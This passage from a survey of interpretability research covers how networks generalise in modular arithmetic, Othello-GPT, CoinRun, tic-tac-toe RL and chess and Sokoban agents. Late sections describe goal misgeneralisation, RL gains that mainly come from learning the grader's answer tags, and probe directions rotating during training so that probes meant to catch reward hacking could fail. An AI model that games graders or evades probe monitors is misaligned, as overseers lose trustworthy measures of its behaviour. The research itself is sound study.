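
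*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found trigonometric addition in a very different kind of network, an image generator trained on pictures of the numbers. The generator also grokked, and it combined periodic features with the same identities.

### Shortcuts that look like mathematics

A network can also learn a rule that is built from true mathematical facts but isn't general. François Charton found such a rule in transformers trained to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The networks learned a list of divisors that depended on the base the numbers were written in, and answered with the largest listed divisor that divided both inputs.

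In base 10, a number's last digit shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, and its last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. No fixed number of final digits shows whether it is divisible by 3. Suppose a rule predicts the greatest common divisor of two numbers by choosing the largest product of 2s and 5s that divides both. For 60 and 84, the rule gives 4, but the right answer is 12. The rule is right whenever the greatest common divisor has no other prime factors. For two large random numbers, the probability of this is the product of (1 − 1/q²) over all primes q except 2 and 5, which is about 84%. This probability depends on the base.

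| Base | Prime factors of the base | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 | 84% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 95% |
| 11 | 11 | 61% |

In base 11, the rule does hardly better than always answering 1, which is right 60.8% of the time. The greatest common divisor of two numbers doesn't depend on the base they are written in, so the rule's dependence on the base shows that it is a shortcut.

David Lowry-Duda described a similar case in 2025, in networks that predict the Möbius function μ(n). The function is 0 if the square of a prime divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The networks did better than guessing, but they did so by using small primes.

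A network can beat the baseline on the Möbius function μ(n) by checking only whether n is even, without learning to tell 1 from −1. About 59% of even numbers have μ(n) = 0, because many are divisible by 4, but only 19% of odd numbers do. The rule "0 if n is even, otherwise 1" is right for half of all numbers, while the baseline of always answering 0 is right for 39%. The rule ignores the number of prime factors, which determines whether a nonzero μ(n) is 1 or −1, so it is right for only half of the odd numbers with nonzero μ(n).

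### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and researchers can't read a whole algorithm from their weights. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found a "bag of heuristics", a set of neurons that each favour answers that fit a simple pattern, such as falling in a certain range or leaving a certain remainder. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) replied that many of these neurons may be part of a more organised system, in which separate groups of neurons (the modules of the title) compute the units, tens and hundreds digits.

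To test this, they found the neurons whose activations best distinguished the digit sums at one position, then patched only those neurons with activations from a donor question. For example, the original question might be 347 + 231 = 578 and the donor 261 + 512 = 773. If the units neurons compute only the units digit, patching them should give 573. The table shows how often a patch changed only the intended digit in addition questions.

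| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

A patch is unlikely to change one digit and leave the other two alone by accident, so the digit groups are real to some degree. But the patches often failed, even though the reported results used the best selection threshold for each group. The groups were also large, and in Llama 3 8B they included about 60% of the MLP neurons in a typical layer.

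The questions in this experiment contained no carries. A carry is the decimal version of wrapping, since the units digit is a sum modulo 10 and the carry records whether that sum reached 10. Baeumel and colleagues tested carries separately by patching the units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes a carry, into 347 + 231. If the neurons also held the carry, the answer would become 582. The patch mostly raised the probability of 572, so the carry must be somewhere else. A model with only digit groups would add correctly only when there is no carry, so a complete account of these models also needs the mechanism that handles carries.

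The evidence that heuristic neurons belong to digit groups is weaker. In a small sample, a neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Those groups match what the neurons respond to, but the neuron that Nikankin and colleagues found for results between 150 and 180 involves both the hundreds and the tens digit.

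Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same heuristic neurons handle arithmetic when the notation changes. They gave three small Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. The form strongly affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B got 75% of multiplications right when they were written as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

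Yet the most important neurons overlapped across the three forms. Among the late MLP neurons, keeping only the shared ones preserved most of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed it. The researchers also took questions the model got right as code or a word problem but wrong as symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none.

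Naganna and colleagues conclude that the forms share a circuit and that failures come from its activations. The overlap supports a shared circuit. The copying experiment is weaker evidence about how the model calculates, because a probe could already read the answer from these layers, so the copied activations may have contained the finished answer. Shared neurons also often had different roles in different forms. Only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 31%. These models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the numbers don't show how a current model calculates.

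### When heuristics amount to structure

Researchers can rarely tell from a single neuron whether it belongs to a bag of heuristics or to an algorithm. In the network that adds modulo 113, each neuron fires for only some sums, so a researcher who studied just one could reasonably call it a heuristic. It is part of an algorithm because the neurons of each frequency together compute one rotation, and the correct answer is the only one that all the frequencies favor, whatever the inputs.

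Heuristics in a language model could combine in the same way. If one neuron fires for even results and another for results with remainder 4 modulo 5, the last digit must be 4. A third neuron, for results from 150 to 159, narrows the answer to 154. If the model has neurons for every remainder modulo 2 and 5 and for every range of ten, and they respond correctly to all inputs, together they determine every answer. They would then form a general method, even though each neuron follows a crude rule. If the neuron for one range were missing, the method would fail only on answers in that range.

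Beckmann and Queloz reserve "principled understanding" for a model that has replaced memorised facts with a compact circuit that connects them, and they expect such circuits to exist alongside heuristics in the same model. One can check compactness by making the task bigger. The three simple rules for addition modulo 5 (for adding 0, adding 4 and pairs that sum to 5) cover 18 of the 25 pairs, but their equivalents modulo 113 cover only 558 of 12,769 pairs, or about 4%. A model that relied on such rules would need many more of them to cover the larger task, while the rotation algorithm handles it with five frequencies.

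## Othello: one network examined by every kind of evidence

A network trained on the board game Othello has to predict moves, and the rules make the state of the board relevant to every move. The state of the board is therefore the structural variable, but it is not the network's answer, as it would be in modular addition. Researchers have gathered almost every kind of evidence about Othello networks, and the results do not all agree.

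### A board the network never receives

Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the same colour. All the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player who cannot trap anything skips the turn.

Suppose letters name the rows and numbers name the columns, with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. White replies at C6, which traps the same disc along a diagonal and turns it white again. The record of the game is now "C5, C6". The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but D5 does not appear in the record, so one has to replay the game to find out which moves are legal next.

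In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of 20 million Othello games. Each of the 60 squares that start empty is one token, and nothing in the input marks C5 and D5 as neighbours. The moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so predicting the next move depended on which moves were legal, not on which were good. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

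To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy of the network without any game that opens at C5, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%. A network that had only memorised its training games could not do that, although some of the boards that follow C5 also arise from other openings.

### Decoding the board

The team then trained probes to label every square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled 20% to 23% of squares, depending on the layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes mislabeled as few as 1.7% on the trained network and about 26% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form.

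The problem was the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the later layers classified more than 99% of squares correctly.

Arithmetic modulo 2 explains the difference. If black is 0 and white is 1, and "mine" is 0 and "yours" is 1, then a disc's colour is the sum, modulo 2, of the player to move and the disc's label. No weighted sum of two such values gives their sum modulo 2, so a linear probe cannot recover the colour from a layer that stores the label and the turn separately, though a nonlinear probe can. The relative labels also suit the game better, because the rules are the same for both players. In the opening above, the disc on D5 is "yours" before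 each of the first three moves, even though its colour changes.

Representing a full board takes 192 directions in the activations, one for each combination of square and label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the label as separate concepts and finds structure that these directions share.

Knowing who played where is enough to predict much of the board, so the scores need a baseline. Garg built one from the record of moves without simulating any flips. Using only the move number and the square's position gave 62% accuracy. Adding which player placed each disc, and when, raised it to 80%. Perfect accuracy is possible because the moves determine the board.

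| Probe on Othello-GPT | Accuracy | Floor without flips | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74% | 80% | None (below the floor) |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99% | 81% | 92% |

The linear score for "mine" and "yours" is therefore strong evidence that the network computes flips, but the linear score for colours is no evidence of this. The nonlinear result probably understates what the network represents, since Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. The best nonlinear probe from 2022 was right on about 98% of squares, which would close roughly 90% of the gap between the same baseline and perfect accuracy. A baseline that included even a crude guess at flips would be higher and would lower all of these shares.

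### Editing the board

Interventions can test whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations partway through a game until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour. They did this in the middle layer and every layer after it, because the next layer otherwise partly restored the original disc. If the network uses the board to predict legal moves, its predictions should now match the edited board.

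Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector, the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", to the activations at each layer. Both teams counted errors by comparing the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions. Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, because it also means that a legal move was missed.

| Edit | Errors if the network ignored the edit | Errors after the edit |
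|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, using the nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, giving a board that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc by adding a vector, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

These edits are better evidence than many interventions provide. A search for a patch that gives the right answer may find one that works through an unrelated pathway. Li and colleagues chose their edits to change the probe's output rather than the network's moves, although they did pick the starting layer that worked best. Merely disrupting the network would also be unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for a different board, especially one that no game can reach.

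### Local rules

The network's internal representation of the board does not fully explain its move predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes decoded the whole board correctly with the first layer at which the network's predicted moves were all legal. From about move 30, the predicted moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the board was correct, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when they required the probes to be correct only on the squares that affect which moves are legal.

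One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a cue such as "this square is empty and has enemy discs around it" is often enough to identify a legal move. That would be a shortcut inside a network that also represents the board. The board representation still matters at this stage, as the last row of the table shows, so the network may run both computations, or make a rough guess early and refine it later.

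Many individual neurons also follow simple rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, counting from 0, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees had little effect on the network's performance, while deleting them sharply reduced its accuracy.

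The team then tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe. For each square, they chose one pattern of discs that makes the square a legal move, switched off the neurons whose rules fit that pattern, and measured the probability the network gave to the move. For squares away from the centre, this probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the move was legal through that pattern, and in 8% of positions where it was legal through a different one. So the neurons contribute to the behaviour their rules describe, but in most positions where the pattern applied, something else kept the probability from falling that far.

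Using local rules to choose legal moves doesn't count against a world model. A move is legal if, in at least one of eight directions, the empty square is followed by a run of "yours" and then a "mine". This makes 960 patterns over the 60 playable squares. A network with an accurate detector for each pattern would apply the rule of Othello exactly, just as enough neurons for ranges and remainders could add up to a general method of arithmetic. The detectors also need the board as input.

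Rules that update the board are more doubtful. Singh and colleagues describe a neuron, found by an earlier team, that responds when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, but if the move at A4 trapped discs only along the row, nothing in the column flips, and other neurons would have to correct the mistake. The probes recover almost the whole board in the later layers, so the corrections mostly work, though the probes' accuracy falls near the end of the game.

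Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any of the opponent's discs, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves stays low but rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with its internal representation of the board becoming less reliable towards the end.

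Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds from each other. They did worst at separating legal moves from moves onto occupied squares. This is surprising because such a move always repeats an earlier token, which a simple program could detect from the record alone. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. It scored an AUC of about 0.68, or 0.75 when applied to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these signals.

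### Does the network reuse its board?

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes a network on small datasets with made-up labels and checks whether it treats equal states alike. It gave a much less favorable result. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games. Their transformer was a different, larger network than Othello-GPT, trained on the same task. Before the probe, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time.

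| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, pretrained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Pretraining on 20 million games did not make the transformer more likely to give identical boards the same label, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. Much of the confusion was between boards with the same legal next moves. The transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing such boards and 0.625 at distinguishing boards whose legal moves differ. When a network fine-tuned to write out the board got it wrong, the board it produced often still had the right set of legal moves.

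This result is compatible with the probes and the edits because the tests measure different things. An edit shows that the network uses the board to predict moves. The inductive bias probe shows which features the network relies on when it learns an unrelated label from 100 examples. Besides the board, its activations contain information such as the last move and which discs have just flipped, and two games can reach the same board with different last moves. Fine-tuning can attach the new label to any of this information. It can attach the label especially easily to the legal moves, because the network was trained to output them.

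The test also drew all its inputs from 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves, so it didn't cover the middle of a game. Two openings that reach the same board must have filled the same squares, so a network that ignored move order would respect state perfectly. That may be why the untrained transformer scored so well, and it makes 0.708 a demanding baseline.

Another experiment by Vafa and colleagues supports the view that the network learned a representation of the board. They trained the networks to answer new questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more discs. The pretrained transformer answered that question correctly 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the untrained one, and it also did better on two questions about where the discs lie. The team reports that networks with better inductive bias scores do better on these tasks, but it gives the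 size of the correlations without their sign, and for the transformer the scores and task performance moved in opposite directions. Pretraining clearly helps when there are enough examples, so the low inductive bias scores don't show that the network cannot reuse its representation of the board.

The training games matter more than the type of network. Cao and colleagues recount earlier work which found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games treated identical boards alike.

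In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on random games and on championship games. Without pretraining on text, the models made 14% to 21% illegal predictions after 200,000 random games, but only 4% to 6% after fewer than 140,000 championship games. Expert games probably resemble one another, so a network can score well on them before it has learned the rules. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 22% and 28% for those trained on championship games, compared with 3% to 6% for those trained on all the random games.

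### What would count as a world model

Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the activations of different models with a linear map and found them highly similar, which they consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because they used the last layer, which must encode the legal moves in any accurate model. The models would agree there even if they had computed those moves in different ways. The edits are better evidence because they change only the board represented inside the network, and the network then computes the legal moves from it.

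The board encoded in Othello-GPT's activations is a world model under the 2025 definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A simple function can recover the board from the activations, but no function of the same kind can recover it from a record of who played where. The board also differs from the output, and changing it changes the predictions. It does not meet their strictest condition, that the output depends on the activations only through the board, because late in the game the network sometimes computes the moves before the board. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has learned a world model only if it tends to extrapolate in line with that model on new tasks, which Othello networks mostly fail to do. The two groups disagree less about the experiments than about whether a world model has to carry over to new tasks.

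Philosophers have tried to work out how much can be concluded from the edits. Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT in the middle of their three tiers, as a model that tracks a changing state of the world, and they give weight to the tracked state's effect on the output. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it for prediction, but disputes the larger conclusions people have drawn. Its example is the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who took the Othello work to support the view that "LLMs build world models" and linked this to understanding. The paper replies that calling the board representation a world model does not justify those conclusions, because a system can reason well with a map it already has and still have no way of making another.

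*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* argues that understanding comes in degrees and requires an internal model that follows real regularities, a stable connection between that model and its target, and reliable predictions. It also predicts that deep learning systems will understand in fragments, through pieces that each work locally and do not match the variables a person would choose. Othello-GPT fits this description fairly well. Its labels are relative to the player, its rules for flipping discs cover small parts of the board, and it probably understands the game better at move 20 than at move 55.

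## Agents trained by reinforcement

Othello-GPT learned by predicting the moves in finished games, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement picks its own moves and learns from the reward. If following a cue earns as much reward as pursuing the goal, training doesn't favour pursuing the goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which in the standard version is always at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to get the coin. Both rules earn the same reward on every training level.

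Even the right test levels can give a misleading score. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with a small agent trained on 100,000 levels. On the test levels, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, while a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it 55.50% of the time. If that baseline is the floor and 100% is the ceiling, the agent closed about 8% of the gap, and even this might come from dodging monsters and lava. In one recording, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in plain view behind it.

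Di Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, the rate at which an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, even when training had always put the coin at the end of the level. The agents may therefore have been weakly drawn to the coin, as well as to the right.

Varying the training levels removes most of the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level.

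Behaviour shows that the agent runs past the coin, but not whether the network fails to detect the coin or detects it and ignores it. A probe wouldn't help much, because the coin is on the screen and its position is probably decodable from any network that preserves its input. Editing the network is a better test. In the 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues changed the weights of a CoinRun agent to blind it to particular hazards, then checked which hazards caused the edited agents to fail. Blinding an agent to the coin in the same way would show how much it uses the coin.

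### Small language models learn tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, looked inside language models before, during and after reinforcement learning. They chose tic-tac-toe because it has only 5,478 reachable positions. A program can find the best moves in each using minimax, which searches every continuation on the assumption that both sides play as well as possible.

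The models were Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, all from 2024 and tiny by current standards. Nagar and Tan trained them with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement for language models. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a program scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

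Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. In this study, a legal move, the right format and a correct answer counted equally toward the score.

| Model | Best move, before training | Best move, after training | After training, board drawn in characters |
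|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.0% | 75.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.4% | 42.1% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.0% | 27.3% | 22.6% |

Formatting doesn't explain the gains, because a program forced the untrained models to use the required format too. Part of the gain may come from learning the study's code for moves, in which 1 to 9 are squares for X and 10 to 18 are squares for O. The larger Qwen model depended heavily on a description of the board in words, as the drop in the last column shows.

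The models did not just memorise the positions. Rotating or reflecting a board gives up to eight versions of the same position, and the 5,478 positions form 765 groups of this kind. With a random split, almost every test board has a rotated or reflected twin in the training data. For a board with seven twins and 80% of all boards in training, the chance that all seven are missing is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. Nagar and Tan therefore trained models on a second split that keeps each group together. The larger Qwen model chose a best move on 72.9% of training boards and 71.9% of boards from groups it had never seen, which a lookup table could not do even if it recognised rotated or reflected boards.

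### Reading the models with a sparse autoencoder

To see what training had changed, Nagar and Tan used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates an activation h with directions d_i from its dictionary,

h ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

where each f_i says how strongly feature i is present and b is a constant. Training the autoencoder makes the sum close to h while keeping most of the f_i at zero. The analysis had five steps:

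1. Train an autoencoder for each layer under study on ordinary web text. Training on tic-tac-toe boards could have built the game's structure into the dictionary.
2. Group the features whose directions are similar.
3. Run the model on every board and rebuild each activation from a chosen group of features.
4. Draw a map with one point per board, using t-SNE, a method that flattens a cloud of points onto a plane and tries to keep neighbours together.
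5. Sort the boards by some property, such as whose turn it is, and compute F, the variation between the classes divided by the variation within them, along the map's main axis.

A high F means the property is prominent on the map. As a check, Nagar and Tan also fitted linear probes to the activations, without the autoencoder or the map. The table shows both measures for a middle layer of the larger Qwen model. For the symmetry group, the AUC measures whether boards from the same group have more similar activations than unrelated boards at the same stage.

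| Property of the board | F before | F after | Probe AUC before | Probe AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game (early, middle, late) | 274 | 2,330 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation (such as "must block") | 82 | 194 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 11 | 39 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

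The turn and the stage were perfectly decodable before training, so reinforcement could not have added them and changed only how prominent they were. The strategic situation, which matters most for choosing a move, was hard to decode both before and after training. A nonlinear probe did slightly better (0.75 before and 0.73 after), and the results for the other two models changed just as little. Even the score of 0.686 may overstate how much the models encoded about strategy, because the stage alone predicts part of the strategic situation. For example, a finished game has at least five pieces on the board. The study didn't measure how well the stage alone predicts the strategic situation.

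The increase in the share explained by the game's stage looks less certain than the decrease in the share explained by the turn. Nagar and Tan also measured both shares along the direction with the most variation in the raw activations. The turn's share fell there too, from 0.151 to 0.062, but the stage's share stayed near 0.20 instead of growing 8.5-fold as it did on the map.

They then used activation patching to find which layers determine the model's move. They built 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board had a single best move, which was different for the two boards in a pair. They copied the activations at the answer position from one run into the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 of the 100 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch. Patches at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Pushing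 the activations along the direction for whose turn it was never switched the answer from a move for X to a move for O.

Nagar and Tan conclude that the gains come from heavier use of cues already in the prompt, and not from new abstractions.

### Why that conclusion goes too far

Both boards in each of those 100 pairs have the same player to move and the same number of pieces. Without any patch, the model played the best move for the board it was given in 72 pairs, and the other board's best move in only 10. It must therefore use the positions of the pieces, not just the turn and the stage of the game. The prompt contains those positions, along with everything else a tic-tac-toe player needs, so the important question is what the model computes from them.

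Nagar and Tan acknowledge that their negative results apply only to the seven properties they tested, which were chosen in advance or found by clustering. None of the seven captures whether a piece in a given empty square would complete a line. A short list of rules that starts with "complete your own line" and "block your opponent's line" is enough for perfect play. A network that followed such rules would not need to sort boards into strategic situations. Also, the patterns along rows, columns and diagonals could already be decoded fairly well before training.

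Another problem is that Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that their probes would miss threats the model works out while it writes. They also read only 11 of the 28 layers.

The model's written reasoning is often wrong, so it doesn't show whether the model learned general structure or a shortcut. In one position, X could win at once by taking the centre and completing the middle row. The model took the centre, but it justified the move with a diagonal that could not win. Nagar and Tan also quote a trace in which the model, playing O, plans several moves ahead "to force a win", and they count its move as optimal. But X threatens to complete a line on each of the two empty squares, so O loses whichever it takes. Both moves are therefore equally good, and the trace shows a false plan, not successful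 look-ahead.

The symmetry result is also weaker than it looks. The model chose corresponding moves on symmetric boards in 56.7% of pairs from groups it had trained on and 57.7% of pairs from groups it had not. When each board has a single best move, a perfect player would always choose corresponding moves, even if it searched each board from scratch without using symmetry. A low rate therefore mostly reflects mistakes. The larger Qwen model was right on about 62% of boards with a single best move. If its mistakes on symmetric boards were unrelated, it would be right on both boards in about 39% of pairs, but it chose corresponding moves in 60.5% of such pairs. Either some positions are easy in every orientation or the model makes some use of symmetry.

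The patches are also limited because the activation may already hold the finished move by layer 25 of 28. Copying it would then change the answer without showing how the model found it. However, in a control, activations from an unrelated board transferred that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. This is hard to reconcile with the finished-move reading, since a finished move should transfer from any board. Transfer was possibly rare because the last layers still check the move against the board in the prompt, where the unrelated board's best square is often taken.

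In whole games, the trained Qwen model played a minimax-optimal move 77% of the time and drew all 16 of its games against a fast commercial model. It lost 84 games to stronger models. Before training, it forfeited 121 of 160 games, usually by making an illegal or unreadable move. The internal evidence does not settle whether the trained model's decent but imperfect play comes from partial rules about lines or from something more general.

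### Agents that look ahead

The evidence of structure is better for agents trained from scratch on huge numbers of varied positions. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They fitted probes throughout its training and found that many human chess concepts became decodable. Since the board determines most of these concepts, decoding them is weak evidence that the program uses them to choose moves.

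In 2024, Jenner and colleagues also tested whether a network uses the information it represents, this time in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Leela's network is a transformer that treats each square of the board as a token, so they could patch the activations for one square at a time. Patching the squares involved in the best future moves had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of its current move. They also found attention heads that pass information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. This figure covers only positions where Leela finds a single best line, so it shows that the network can look ahead, but not that it always does.

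Bush and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Their agent had no built-in model of the game and no planning program. For each square, linear probes decoded the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, which together amount to a plan. Editing this plan in the agent's activations changed its behaviour to match. The plans also appeared in training at about the same time as the agent began to do better when given extra computing time before acting, as one would expect if it used that time to plan.

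A plan of this kind is a good structural variable because the network has to work out where the boxes will go, whereas the coin's position in CoinRun and the turn in tic-tac-toe are part of the input. None of these networks is recent, but they show that reinforcement can teach a network to plan rather than just follow a cue.

### What reinforcement changes inside a language model

A language model has already learned a lot before reinforcement starts, so gains from reinforcement may come from abilities it already had. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on mathematics. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from all stages of training, because separate autoencoders for each stage would number their features differently. Each feature therefore has the same direction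 throughout, and its drift is its average strength at the end minus its average strength at the start.

Only about ten features changed much, and the largest changes were in late layers. The features that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and breaks between steps. Those that weakened respond to the things a problem is about, their units, and connecting text.

Du and colleagues scored each answer in several ways. Strict accuracy requires the right answer inside the required tags, lenient accuracy requires only the right answer in any format, and the tag rate measures only whether the tags are present. They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the activations of the model from before reinforcement.

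| Model | Strict accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Before reinforcement, with the directions added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Lenient accuracy changed much less. A tester who saw only strict accuracy would have concluded that the model had become more than three times as good at mathematics, when it had mainly learned to put its answers in the tags the grader checks. Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way the designers didn't intend, so this doesn't qualify, because the designers wanted the tags. But it has the same effect on the score. In the tic-tac-toe study, formatting explained little of the improvement, perhaps because the untrained models could hardly choose a legal move, let alone a good one.

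Longer training improved the mathematics somewhat, with lenient accuracy rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 further steps. Formatting strengthened first, and about 86% of that change was complete within 50 steps.

Du and colleagues also looked at 29 school-level problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the earlier model solved all 29 at least once, and an average of 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. Reinforcement had therefore made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. The sample is small and favours this result, since the problems a short training run fixes are likely to be those the model nearly solved before.

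One finding suggests that reinforcement changes more than style. Removing a small set of features linked to arithmetic reasoning sharply lowered accuracy, while removing a matched set of formatting features had almost no effect. Adding the reasoning features to the earlier model recovered little of the gain. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can make it write a tag, but reasoning seems to need features that change from step to step.

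Reinforcement learning can also change how a model represents information without removing it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained with GRPO, using 200 reasoning questions and 200 factual questions of similar length. In both models, a single direction separated the two kinds of question with an AUC of 1.00. But the two models' directions were quite different, with an average cosine of 0.453.

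The perfect score is weak evidence about reasoning, because a classifier that used only the words of the questions had an AUC of 0.991, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Nabi therefore writes about factual recall and doesn't claim to have found memorisation. The rotation is the more useful result, but Nabi didn't train the second model, so other differences in how the two models were made could contribute to it. The rotation also contrasts with the small drift that Du and colleagues measured in a different model with a different method.

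If other directions rotate like this, a probe fitted before reinforcement could fail afterwards even though the agent still represents the information. This would be a problem for anyone using a probe to catch reward hacking, because the training that might produce the hacking could also rotate the direction the probe reads. They would need to refit the probe on new labelled examples as training went on.

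### Agents that search for mathematical solutions

In some mathematical problems, an agent looks for a sequence of moves that anyone can check. A sequence that reaches the goal is a proof however the agent found it, so a shortcut leaves problems unsolved rather than producing wrong answers.

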